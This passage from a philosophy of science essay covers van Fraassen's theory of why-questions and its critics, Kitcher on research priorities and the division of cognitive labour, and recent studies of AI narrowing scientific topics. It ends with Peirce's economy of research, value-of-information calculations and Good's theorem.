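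Millson (2021), in *A Defeasible Calculus for Zetetic Agents*, argues that AI researchers have an interest in norms for wondering, because a generally intelligent system should be able to inquire rationally. Part of the work is already automatic. In 2017 Szymon Chlebowski, Adam Kups and Maciej Komosinski published research on generating and optimising search scenarios by computer. Such a program needs a main question and any premises before it can start, and it also needs a standard for preferring one scenario to another. In the officer's case, it could find one valid plan that begins with the drinkers and another that begins with the water. To choose between them, it would need to know what she cares about, such as saving time or sparing the sick a visit. (Decision theorists rank questions by what an inquirer can expect to gain from asking them.)

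## How interests fix what counts as an answer to a why-question

Hintikka and Wiśniewski describe inquirers who mostly ask questions whose possible answers they can list or describe beforehand. If a health officer asks who fell ill first, she knows that she is looking for a person. Why-questions are harder, partly because the same sentence can express several different why-questions.

Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, takes the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" This can mean why it was Adam who ate it, why he chose the apple over the other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he did not hand it back, but not why he passed over the pears. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton to make the same point. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and he replies that that's where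 the money is. The priest wanted to know why he did not earn an honest living, but Sutton explained why he preferred banks to, say, corner shops. (The story is apocryphal, according to the blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*.)

### Topic, contrast and relevance

Van Fraassen analyses a why-question into three parts:

- The topic, P, is the statement that the asker wants explained.
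- The contrast class, X, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, such as Adam's eating the apple, the pear or the fig.
- The relevance relation, R, determines what kind of reason she is asking for, such as a motive, a function or an event that led up to the topic.

The question is then the triple ⟨P, X, R⟩. The words usually give only the topic, P, and the context, which includes the speakers' interests, supplies X and R. Suppose a father asks his son why the porch light is on. "Because the switch is closed" is an impudent reply if the father wants to know whether they are expecting company, but a helpful one if they are rewiring the house and he is afraid of a short circuit.

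Suppose the officer has found that the well made her forty patients ill after rain washed sewage through its cover, which the council had failed to repair. People in the town can still use "Why did they fall ill?" to ask several different questions.

| Contrast | Kind of reason wanted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| These forty, not their neighbours | How they were exposed | They drank from the well |
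| This week, not last week | What changed | Rain washed sewage into the well |
| This week, not last week | Who was at fault | The council had not repaired the cover |

"They drank from the well" does not explain why they fell ill this week, since they had been drinking from it all year.

Van Fraassen denies that different answers to a why-question are just fragments of one complete explanation. In an example he borrows from N. R. Hanson, a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to faulty brakes and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner takes the brakes as given and imagines the shrubbery gone, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and imagines the brakes working, and nobody can do both at once. Van Fraassen thinks an omniscient being with no particular interests would have all the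 information needed to answer any why-question, but would have no explanations because no why-question would ever occur to it.

### Direct answers and good answers

Van Fraassen defines a direct answer as a statement of the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A bears the relevance relation R to the topic P and the contrast class X. The answer is true if P and A are true and every other member of X is false. He thinks that "because" only signals that A is relevant in this way.

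A why-question therefore presupposes that its topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that there is some relevant truth to cite. It arises for a group of people if what they accept implies the first two and does not rule out the third. This explains why people are sometimes right to refuse to answer. Only people with untreated syphilis get the disease paresis, and few of them do. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers do not, a doctor can answer that he had untreated syphilis. But if every member of the son's club has had untreated syphilis, and someone asks why he alone has paresis, the doctor has no answer.

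Van Fraassen judges a direct answer by three tests, in which he has less confidence than in the rest of his theory.

- Probability: how likely is A, given what the people in the context accept?
- Favouring: how far does A single out the topic from the alternatives? For this test people have to set aside some of what they know, because they already know that the topic is true.
- Comparison: is some other answer more probable, does it favour the topic more, or does it make A irrelevant?

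An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. Van Fraassen imagines a thousand possible outcomes. Ten of them, including the one that happened, have a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. Given the answer A, the outcome that happened has a probability of 0.09, and every other outcome has a probability of about 0.0009. Without A, nine other outcomes were as probable as the one that happened, but given A, it is about a hundred times as probable as any of them.

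His example for the comparison test is a university that admits a smaller proportion of women than of men, although each department admits both at about the same rate, because more women apply to the departments that reject most applicants. If someone asks why Janet was not admitted, "Because she is a woman" seems to favour the topic. But once we know that she applied to study history, her sex makes no further difference to her probability of rejection. "Because she applied to history" is therefore the better answer.

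### The tower and the shadow

Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated the subject after 1948, held that an explanation gives good grounds for believing that the thing explained happened. This lets in too much. If a tower of height h casts a shadow of length l when the sun is at an angle α above the horizon, then

l = h / tan α, and equally h = l × tan α.

We can work out either length from the other, but people usually accept only that the height explains the shadow.

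Van Fraassen tells a story in which a tower's shadow is supposed to explain its height, rather than the reverse. A guest at a French country house complains that the shadow spoils the terrace at teatime. The owner, the Chevalier, says that he built the tower in 1930 in memory of Marie Antoinette and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old. The shadow's length follows from that height by the laws of optics. That night a housemaid tells the guest that the Chevalier had killed a maid he loved and built the tower where she died. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high.

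The story is meant to show that the asymmetry comes from the relevance relation and not from the order of causes in the world. The shadow's length helps to explain the tower when people want to know what the builder intended, but not when they want to know what produced the shadow.

Philip Kitcher objected that the builder's intention, not the shadow, explains the tower's height. A small change to the story supports him. Suppose the Chevalier got the angle wrong, so the shadow always stops short of the terrace. His vow would explain the height just as well, although no shadow of the length he wanted ever existed. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, defends van Fraassen but concedes that van Fraassen reinterpreted Hempel's problem instead of solving it as it stood.

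### Whether anything can explain anything

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, made a more general objection. Van Fraassen's definitions put no limit on R, so they seem to allow any truth to explain any other. Suppose that "The mayor is married" (A) and "The well made forty people ill" (B) are both true. Kitcher's version of the argument, which Cani quotes, then goes as follows.

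1. Make B the topic, and contrast it only with its denial, so that X = {B, not B}.
2. Let R be the relation that A bears to ⟨B, X⟩ and that nothing else bears to anything. Logicians treat a relation as a set of ordered pairs, so R = {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩} is a perfectly good one.
3. Check that the question arises. The officer accepts B, and nothing she accepts implies that A is false.
4. Apply the definition of a direct answer. A is true, B is true, the denial of B is false, and A bears R to the topic and contrast class.

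So "The well made forty people ill because the mayor is married" is a true direct answer, and the question has no other.

Van Fraassen could say that this answer fails the favouring test, since the mayor's marriage does not make the well more likely to be the source. But we can easily get round the test by replacing A with "The mayor is married, and either he is not married or the well made forty people ill." This statement is also true, and it implies the topic, so it gets the highest possible score for favouring. If we define R so that only this statement is relevant, it also has no rivals.

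Kitcher and Salmon also gave a less artificial example. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than another day that year, and wants an answer in terms of the influence of the stars. A true description of the planets' positions would seem to count as an answer. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that van Fraassen faced a dilemma. If he leaves the relevance relation R unrestricted, any truth can count as explaining any other. If he restricts it, he has to admit that a good theory can have an objective merit besides fitting what people observe. That would conflict with his view that explanatory power, so far as it goes beyond fit and informativeness, reflects only the interests of a theory's users.

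Alan Richardson replied that van Fraassen had restricted the relevance relation R all along. *The Scientific Image* states that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context chooses only among the scientifically relevant factors. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, develop this reply, arguing that people who accept no astrological theory can reject the question about Kennedy. Lloyd and Anderson also point out that Kitcher and Salmon themselves rejected it "in the context of twentieth-century science", and argue that nobody has any other way to find out which factors are objectively relevant. If a man says that smoking is irrelevant to lung cancer because his tarot reader told him so, he has no scientific ground for rejecting a question about smokers. He can at most say that he does not know the answer. Lloyd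 and Anderson conclude that van Fraassen and his critics would accept and reject the same explanations in practice, and differ only over what makes a relation objective.

This rules out astrology and the mayor's marriage, but it does not help with the tower, because optics connects the height and the shadow in both directions. It also leaves a problem about mistaken science. A doctor in the 1840s who blamed cholera on bad air agreed with much of the accepted medicine of his day. If the air really was foul, and accepted theory determines what is relevant, then his answer was true, even though his patients had caught the disease from their water. Van Fraassen's wording does not settle the case, because he writes of factors "which are (or which the scientific theory lists as) objectively relevant". If he means factors that really are relevant, the doctor was wrong, but Kitcher and Salmon have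 the objective restriction they asked for. He can keep his view of explanation if he means factors that the theory lists, but then he has to count the doctor's answer as true.

### When nobody can imagine the answer

Sylvain Bromberger, who began the modern study of why-questions around 1960, was interested in people who do not know what an answer would look like. A person may be sure that a question has a right answer but have a decisive objection to every answer she can think of. In other cases, she could not even conceive of the right answer. Le Verrier was arguably in the second position with Mercury's orbit, since he could hardly have conceived of Einstein's curved spacetime.

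Sintonen (1993), in *In Search of Explanations*, explains why this happens more with why-questions than with others. Anyone who speaks the language can form possible answers to "Who shot the governor?" by filling in names. Bromberger argued that someone who knows the language and knows that something happened still needs a theory to tell what would count as a reason for it.

This is a problem for the idea that an asker's interests determine R. If Le Verrier was asking for a piece of matter that pulled on Mercury, Einstein answered a different question. If he was asking for whatever affects the orbits of planets, Einstein did answer him, but what was relevant depended on physics rather than on Le Verrier's own idea of a good answer.

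Sintonen tried to fit why-questions into Hintikka's interrogative model. He was wary of treating explanation purely as conversation, because if it is only "what goes between me and my pals, it is too easy". In his version, an inquirer knows that something happened and looks for answers from nature that, together with her background theory, imply that it happened. She may not use the event itself as an answer, because that would beg the question.

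An experiment cannot directly answer a why-question, so the inquirer first has to break it down into questions that experiments or observations can answer. Sintonen's example is Alfred Russel Wallace, who wanted to know how species originate. Thomas Malthus's essay on human populations made him think of the huge numbers of animals that die every year, and he asked why some die and some live. He could divide this into smaller questions about who escapes disease (the healthiest), who escapes enemies (the strongest, the swiftest or the most cunning), and who survives famine (the best hunters, or those with the best digestion). From these answers he worked back to natural selection, which gave him an answer to his original question. Charles Darwin similarly ran experiments to find out whether seeds could survive a journey in icy water.

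Sintonen describes well how people look for explanations, but Wallace could divide his question only because he already had Malthus's theory to suggest the parts. An inquirer without a suitable theory is still in Bromberger's predicament. Sintonen also accepts that the model inherits Hempel's problem with asymmetry. An inquirer could ask nature for the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun, then derive the height of the tower without explaining it.

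### Choosing a question and settling its answer

Almost everyone accepts that people's interests determine which why-question they are asking. This includes Kitcher and Salmon, who regarded van Fraassen's theory as the best available account of how context affects requests for explanation. This claim is easily confused with a stronger one, that interests also help determine whether an answer is correct once the question is fixed. The critics deny the stronger claim.

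Van Fraassen's best argument for the disputed claim concerns statements about what would have happened. Suppose a fuse leads to a barrel of gunpowder. One person says that if Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion. Another, thinking of how careful Tom is, says there would be no explosion because he would disconnect the fuse first. Van Fraassen thinks neither is mistaken, since they hold different things fixed. He also thinks explanations depend on statements of this kind. But once the two people say what they are holding fixed, their interests no longer affect the truth of what they say, because whether the powder would explode if Tom lit a connected fuse depends on the powder.

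Much of the dispute therefore depends on what belongs to the question. If R is part of it, as van Fraassen says, his theory leaves little for interests to settle once the question is fixed. They may still affect how good an answer is, because he lets context determine which background knowledge is set aside in the favouring test. If the question is only "Why P and not the rest of X?", interests help determine which answers count, and the critics can fairly ask what prevents interests from selecting the wrong ones.

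Recent defenders of the pragmatic approach tend to hold that explanation depends on both the audience and the world. Angela Potochnik argued in a 2016 paper that an explanation must depict what is responsible for the thing explained and also be able to give its audience understanding, and that philosophers had neglected the audience. Cani argues that one can accept van Fraassen's analysis of why-questions and still be a realist. When Ernest Rutherford explained how atoms scatter alpha particles, physicists were already looking for an explanation in the small-scale structure of matter, which helped make his answer acceptable. His answer can still be a true description of atoms.

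Philosophers have since taken the debate beyond the natural sciences. Erickson (2024) applies it to logic, where one might prefer a theory because it explains more. In metaphysics, philosophers often explain a fact by citing another that grounds it, meaning that the grounding fact makes the other hold and could not hold without it. Lee (2024), in *The Pragmatics of Metaphysics Explanation*, reports that many metaphysicians, though not all, think such explanations are true because of mind-independent features of the world.

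## Who decides which scientific questions matter

Philip Kitcher, who had accused van Fraassen of putting no limits on relevance, later gave people's interests a large role in his own account of science. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he argued that scientists seek significant truths rather than truth as such, because most truths are worthless. Nobody wants, for example, a full record of where every object in an office stood at each moment of last year. Kitcher thought that significance depends on what a particular group of people need and are curious about. If so, a society that pays for research has to decide whose needs and curiosity should count.

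### Maps and significance graphs

Kitcher compares science to map-making. In *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, Brown (2010) illustrates the comparison with three maps. A topographic map shows the hills but is little help in getting around a city. An electoral map has no roads, and a subway map distorts distances to make the lines easier to follow. No map contains enough information for every purpose; only the territory itself does. Kitcher concludes that there is no ideal atlas, and no list of truths that scientists everywhere should aim at. He remains a realist about truth, however. Passengers' interests explain why a subway map shows stations, but they don't determine whether it shows them in the correct order.

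Kitcher argues that we cannot objectively rank the importance of truths by how much they explain, because any truth can figure in infinitely many explanations. Magnus (2008) points out in *Regarding scientific significance* that counting the discoveries a truth leads to does not work either, since a truth that helps people catalogue trivia can lead to endless discoveries.

Kitcher shows where a scientific question's significance comes from with a graph. An arrow from one question to another means that the second matters because the first does. Magnus gives the example of research on syphilis before anyone had found the bacterium that causes it.

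```
            How can people stay healthy?
               │                  │
               ▼                  ▼
   What causes syphilis?   How can doctors treat it?
               │                  │
               └────────┬─────────┘
                        ▼
   How does syphilis vary with climate and season?
```

Researchers asked how the disease varied with climate and season because the pattern might be a clue to its cause or to a treatment. Once they had found the bacterium responsible, they no longer needed that clue, so the question about climate stopped mattering even though it still had a true answer.

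Some questions have to matter for their own sake, because other questions derive their significance from them. Some of these come from practical needs such as health. Others come from what Kitcher calls natural curiosity, such as a child's wonder at a *Tyrannosaurus* skeleton. The questions that derive their significance from these can draw on both sources. A project to clone sheep might matter for developmental biology, for farming, and because people find sheep interesting, so nobody can neatly divide science into a pure part and a practical part.

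Brown calls natural curiosity "a weak peg" on which to hang the significance of science. Kitcher had rejected other proposed aims of science, such as finding the laws of nature, by asking why achieving them would be valuable, but he has little to say about why learning about dinosaurs would be valuable. Brown prefers to derive significance from the problems that arise in people's activities, as Dewey described them, but Dewey's account has its own difficulty with research that nobody needs.

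### Well-ordered science

Richardson's *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society* describes two extremes that Kitcher rejects: letting scientists answer only to their own standards, and "vulgar democracy", which is unconstrained majority rule by people who have not learned about the research. Kitcher asks what a group of ideal representatives would decide if they went through the following steps.

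1. They start with their own preferences. Scientists explain what research could deliver, and the representatives' preferences change as they learn.
2. They listen to what the others need, adjust their preferences again and try to agree on priorities, with a vote if necessary.
3. Experts propose projects that would serve these priorities and estimate the odds of success, admitting where they are unsure or disagree.
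4. The representatives weigh the costs and benefits, set moral limits on how researchers may work, and choose which projects to support and by how much.
5. When the results are in, they decide how to share and apply them.

For Kitcher, science is well-ordered if it pursues the projects that representatives at an imagined meeting would choose after listening to the people affected, however projects are actually chosen. He uses this meeting as a standard for criticising current research priorities. For example, critics of medical research say that only ten per cent of the money goes to diseases that account for ninety per cent of the world's disease burden. Representatives who had listened to poor patients would presumably not choose that. Kitcher does not want anyone to hold the meeting, and thinks that imitating it across a whole population would probably be a very bad idea.

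In 2001 Kitcher modelled the ideal on John Rawls's theory of justice, and justified it by pointing out that his readers' societies already accepted democracy. In *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), he based it on a fuller account of value judgements and a view of democracy taken from Dewey, according to the book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. He also extended the ideal beyond the research agenda, for instance to rules for experiments on animals. The representatives now had to speak for every human point of view in all countries, including the views of people not yet born.

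### Whether the ideal can guide anyone

Early critics, including Longino in *Science and the Common Good*, thought Kitcher's ideal was too remote from real conditions to guide policy. Kitcher replied that they were confusing a goal with the means of reaching it, and that without a goal, reforms would be "leaps in the dark".

This reply works only if people can find out what the destination is. Larroulet Philippi (2019) argues in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* that they cannot. Rawls's imaginary deliberators know nothing about their own circumstances and choose from a short list of principles, yet philosophers still dispute what they would choose. Kitcher's deliberators have a harder task, because they must balance the needs of all present and future people and then produce a complete list of research projects. Larroulet Philippi also borrows the economist Amartya Sen's point that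 people can recognise less discrimination as an improvement without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like. Similarly, they can recognise more research on neglected diseases as an improvement without knowing what the ideal research agenda is.

Kitcher's standard may still be useful in a weaker form. Magnus concedes that it yields no precise agenda for basic research, but thinks it can draw attention to features that make actual arrangements better or worse. For example, a funding body that never hears from patients is plausibly worse for it.

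A different objection concerns why anyone should obey an imaginary vote. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, points out that many of the benefits of democracy, such as its effects on citizens' characters, require people to take part in real decisions. He adds that the neglect of poor people's diseases would fail any plausible test of equality, so critics can condemn it without working out how people would have voted. This seems right, and it means the imaginary vote is needed only in harder cases, where its result is also hardest to predict.

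The scientists who teach the representatives could also steer their choices. Kitcher's procedure offers some protection, since on Magnus's reading the representatives choose which questions matter in themselves, and the experts only work out which projects would help answer them. But a representative who has spent a month with palaeontologists may well become more curious about dinosaurs. Teaching her about a subject without affecting her interest in it is probably impossible.

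It is also unclear who should take part. By including all human perspectives, Kitcher avoided favouring rich countries or people now alive, but he made the outcome harder to work out. *Science in a Democratic Society* therefore answers the complaint about participation better than its predecessor did, but answers Larroulet Philippi's objection less well.

### The Republic of Science

Others would leave the choice to scientists. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a 1945 report to the US president, the engineer Vannevar Bush recommended that the government pay for basic research and let researchers follow their curiosity. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had argued against Soviet plans to direct science, explains how such freedom could produce order. He compares scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. A central planner could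 not tell each of them what to do next, because every piece that someone fits changes what the others can do. They do best if they work in sight of one another and respond to each new piece.

Polanyi thought that scientists coordinate their work much as producers in a market do, except that scientists respond to published results and professional opinion instead of prices. They also judge projects by shared standards of plausibility, scientific value and originality, which keeps them from wasting effort. These standards can conflict, because an original idea often looks implausible.

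Polanyi's puzzle analogy shows why a ministry would be bad at choosing a chemist's next experiment. It is less helpful for deciding which questions to pursue, because his players are already working on the same puzzle. Scientists could coordinate perfectly on questions that interest them and still neglect the diseases of the poor. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but would moderate his conclusions. *Commercialization and the limits of well ordered science* argues that Kitcher's ideal takes too little account of how commerce has changed research.

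### Dividing scientists between two projects

Even when scientists agree on the question and each chooses sensibly, they may divide their work badly. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that geology was better off because they did, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable. This partly answers Feyerabend's question about when to leave one of Lakatos's degenerating programmes, because a community does not need all its members to leave at once.

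Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays, which everyone considers more promising, or build models and guess. In his simplest version, the chance that a method succeeds with n chemists working on it is

p(n) = P × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where P is its chance with unlimited labour and k measures how quickly extra people help. He assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances add up. With N chemists in all, the best number to put on X-rays is

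n = (kN + ln P₁ − ln P₂) / 2k,

where P₁ is for X-rays and P₂ for models. Suppose there are 20 chemists, P₁ is 0.6, P₂ is 0.3 and k is 0.5. The formula gives 10.7, so about 11 should use X-rays and 9 should build models.

| How the chemists choose | X-rays | Models | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Everyone wants the prize | 14 | 6 | 0.88 |
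| Best for the community | 11 | 9 | 0.89 |

The twentieth chemist on X-rays adds almost nothing, but as the first to build models she would add about 0.12. A public-spirited chemist might switch for this reason. A selfish one might also switch if there is a prize for finding the structure and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. With all 20 on X-rays, each has a 0.03 chance of winning (0.60/20), while the first to switch has a chance of 0.12. Others follow until nobody can gain by moving, which happens when six are building models. They stop short of nine because each considers only her own chance of winning and ignores how much she adds to a method's chance of success.

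Prizes work less well if a method needs several people before it makes much progress. In Kitcher's second formula, a method's chance of success rises slowly as the first people join, then quickly, and then levels off. If each method reaches its ceiling with six chemists, a chemist who switches to model-building alone has only about a 0.02 chance of winning the prize, compared with 0.03 if she stays with X-rays, so nobody switches. If two switch together, each has a chance of about 0.04, and others will want to join them. Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory directors could be useful because they can move several people at once.

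In 2003, Michael Strevens developed the argument into a defence of the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg object that both models give very different results if one slightly weakens two of their assumptions, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Kitcher's chemists, for instance, know each method's chance of success and how many people are using it. In *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017), Romero objects that the priority rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's work, so they may give credit for false findings.

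The model gives Polanyi some support, since the chemists in it divide themselves up fairly well without a planner. But someone still had to choose which molecule to offer a prize for.

### AI and the range of topics

Scientists who use artificial intelligence (AI) seem to be converging on certain topics, and they benefit from it. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. The model agreed well with human experts, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 1 means no errors, and identified 310,957 papers, under one per cent of the total.

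Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Random batches of AI papers typically spread over 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another.

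A topic's popularity and funding had almost no bearing on whether scientists used AI to study it. The amount of available data mattered much more. Hao and colleagues worry that scientists will neglect questions for which data are scarce, such as questions about the origins of natural phenomena. In Kitcher's model, scientists spread out because they have to share a prize. Citations may not have this effect, since a crowded topic also has more people who can cite the work.

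The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science now with science before AI. Because AI papers are under one per cent of the total, science as a whole could be as broad as ever. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and that they miss any AI use that authors do not mention. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) treats the numbers as specific to their context and adds that narrowing need not be bad. If Romero is right that scientists repeat too little of one another's work, some extra overlap could help.

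Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) confirmed that work using AI is concentrated. In *When AI Meets Science*, they analysed 227 million works and separated those that used AI as a method from those that only mentioned it. The works that used AI clustered in a few topics with close ties to computer science.

There is less evidence that whole disciplines have narrowed since chatbots arrived. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but had begun to do so long before 2022. Biomedical papers seemed to grow more alike after 2022, mostly because journals had standardised their statements about licences and authors' roles. Most of the apparent loss of variety disappeared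 when Bekkerman and colleagues filtered out 105 such phrases. These results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues, who compared two kinds of paper within each field.

AI can also propose the questions. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave AI systems sets of five related papers and asked for new, original research ideas. The resulting 219,655 ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same areas. They also stayed closer to the five starting papers than later human work did, with an average distance of 0.32 compared with 0.41. The comparison may account for part of this second difference, because it included later papers that cited only one of the five, perhaps in passing. Most of the language models were small, but the most capable, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range of ideas, so limited ability probably doesn't fully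 explain the narrowness.

AI systems could also influence the choice of topics by judging research. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two models score published articles. GPT-OSS-120B tended to give higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells than to work involving surveys, patients or students. This might reflect real differences in quality, but Gemma 3 27B favoured different topics, including machine learning, so at least one of the models was biased. If a funding body relied on such scores, a model's tendency to favour certain topics would help determine which questions matter, even though nobody chose that tendency.

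## What an experiment is worth, and to whom

A scientist who knows which questions matter still has to decide how much to spend on each. Peirce published a short note on this problem in 1879. His solution, as Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* explains, is to divide the money so that a little more spent on any problem would bring the same extra benefit. Otherwise the scientist could do better by moving some money from one problem to another. Economists had begun to reason this way less than a decade earlier, and Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, thinks the note may be the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

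In *Economy of Research*, Peirce turns the rule into a procedure. Start with the most profitable study, continue until its next step is no more profitable than the first step of another, and then carry both forward together. Suppose the health officer has four days to investigate the town's well and its grain, and expects these benefits:

| Day spent on it | Well | Grain |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 7 |
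| Second | 6 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 3 |

She should spend the first and third days on the well and the second and fourth on the grain, for a total of 28. Three days on the well and one on the grain would bring only 27. If a day on the grain cost twice as much as a day on the well, she would have to halve the grain's figures before comparing them.

Peirce thought the same reasoning determines how precise a result should be, since each further gain in precision usually adds less value and costs more. His example in *The Evaluation of Exactitude* is a survey by the comic writer John Phoenix, who measured one part of a route at great expense and relied on a driver's guess for the rest. If the typical error is 100 metres for the guess and 1 metre for the measurement, and the errors are independent, the total has a typical error of about 100.005 metres, which a perfect measurement would reduce by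 half a centimetre.

Peirce ended his note by observing that the rule assumes the investigator wants the truth, and that the economics are "entirely different" for someone who wants personal distinction. Kitcher's chemists, who compete for a prize, are an example of the second kind of investigator. But even an investigator who wants only the truth needs figures like the 10 and the 7, and Peirce's rule does not supply them.

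### Working out what a test is worth

Decision theorists can calculate such figures when an inquirer has a decision to make. Suppose the officer has a credence of 0.5 that the well is the source of the illness, and must either close it or leave it open. Closing it brings a loss of 30 on the scale she uses to compare illness with the trouble of carrying water. Leaving it open brings a loss of 100 if it is the source and no loss if it is not. Without more evidence she should close it, because leaving it open has an expected loss of 50.

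The laboratory offers her two tests:

- Test A always gives a verdict, and is right 90% of the time whether or not the well is the source.
- Test B settles the question 60% of the time, whichever answer is true. Otherwise it gives no result, and her credence stays at 0.5.

The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after the test, minus the expected utility of choosing now:

VOI = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a).

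Here e is a possible result, a is an act open to her, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of that act once she knows the result. Costs count as negative utilities.

Test A has an even chance of pointing to the well. If it does, her credence will be 0.9 and she will close the well, at a cost of 30. If it clears the well, her credence will fall to 0.1 and she will leave the well open, at an expected cost of 10. Her expected cost with test A is therefore 20, compared with 30 if she decides now, so the test is worth 10. Test B has a 30% chance of proving that the well is safe, which would save her 30. Otherwise she will close the well, as she would have done without the test. Test B is therefore worth 9.

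Now suppose there is a clean well next door, so that closing this one costs only 10. Test A is then worth nothing, because even if it clears the well, leaving the well open has an expected cost of 10, the same as closing it. Test B is worth 3, because it still has a 30% chance of saving her the 10. Test A is worth more than test B if closing the well costs between 25 and 75, and less if closing it costs less than 25 or more than 75.

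### Why free evidence should not hurt

Neither test had a negative value, whatever closing the well cost. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, free evidence never has a negative value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. You could estimate its chance of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, or given everything you know about the race. If probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both numbers are correct, so why should you base your bet on the second?

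Good answered that a person can expect to choose at least as well with more evidence. The proof is easy to follow with test A and a closing cost of 30. Each figure below is the probability of a result multiplied by the expected utility of an act given that result.

| Act | Test A points to the well | Test A clears the well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the well | −15 | −15 | −30 |
| Leave it open | −45 | −5 | −50 |
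| Best act for each result | −15 | −5 | −20 |

If the officer decides now, she has to pick one act for both columns, and her best total is −30. If she waits for the result, she can pick the best figure in each column. Waiting cannot lower her best total, because she could still choose the same act in both columns. Waiting raises it unless a single act is best whatever the result.

Others had found versions of this argument before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note that Brian Skyrms discovered in 1986, and Leonard Savage published a proof in 1954. Torsell adds Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who discussed the example of a card lying face down in a 1931 paper. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13 if you know only that it came from a full pack, but 1/5 if you notice a mark on its back and know that a fifth of the marked cards are court cards.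 Hosiasson showed that, over a series of bets, someone with more information can expect to gain at least as much as someone with less.

The proof depends on several conditions:

- The evidence costs nothing.
- The person is sure that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. If she suspects that she will misread the evidence, she may have a good reason to avoid it.
- Getting the evidence does not alter how the acts would turn out.
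- Her credences and utilities are exact numbers. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise ones, on the plausible theories of how such people should decide.

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would enjoy the novel more as long as she does not know who the villain is, so she rationally prefers not to read a plot summary before choosing. One could reply that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one, but then the summary takes away one of her options, and Good's proof assumes that she has the same options whether or not she reads it.

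Another of his examples is more surprising, because the evidence doesn't change the options. A psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would choose without any help, and puts a dollar in that box. Someone who has seen the boxes then offers you a note naming the one with the dollar, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. If you ignore it, you can expect to get the dollar, because the psychologist put it in the box you were predicted to choose. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected gain falls to 90 cents even though the note is informative. Schwarz assumes causal decision theory here, which says that people should judge acts by their expected effects.

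Such cases are rare, but Good's conditions can also fail for the officer when no psychologist is involved. Good's theorem covers a free test on a jar of well water, but not closing the well for a week as an experiment, because the closure would itself affect who falls ill.

### Measuring knowledge without a decision

A historian of the outbreak has no well to close, so she cannot calculate the value of information in this way. In 1956 the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than reach decisions. Lindley took it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures uncertainty by entropy:

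H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. An evenly balanced yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit. One with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and a settled question has none.

The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy before it, minus the average entropy after it:

EIG = H(before) − Σₑ P(e) × H(after e).

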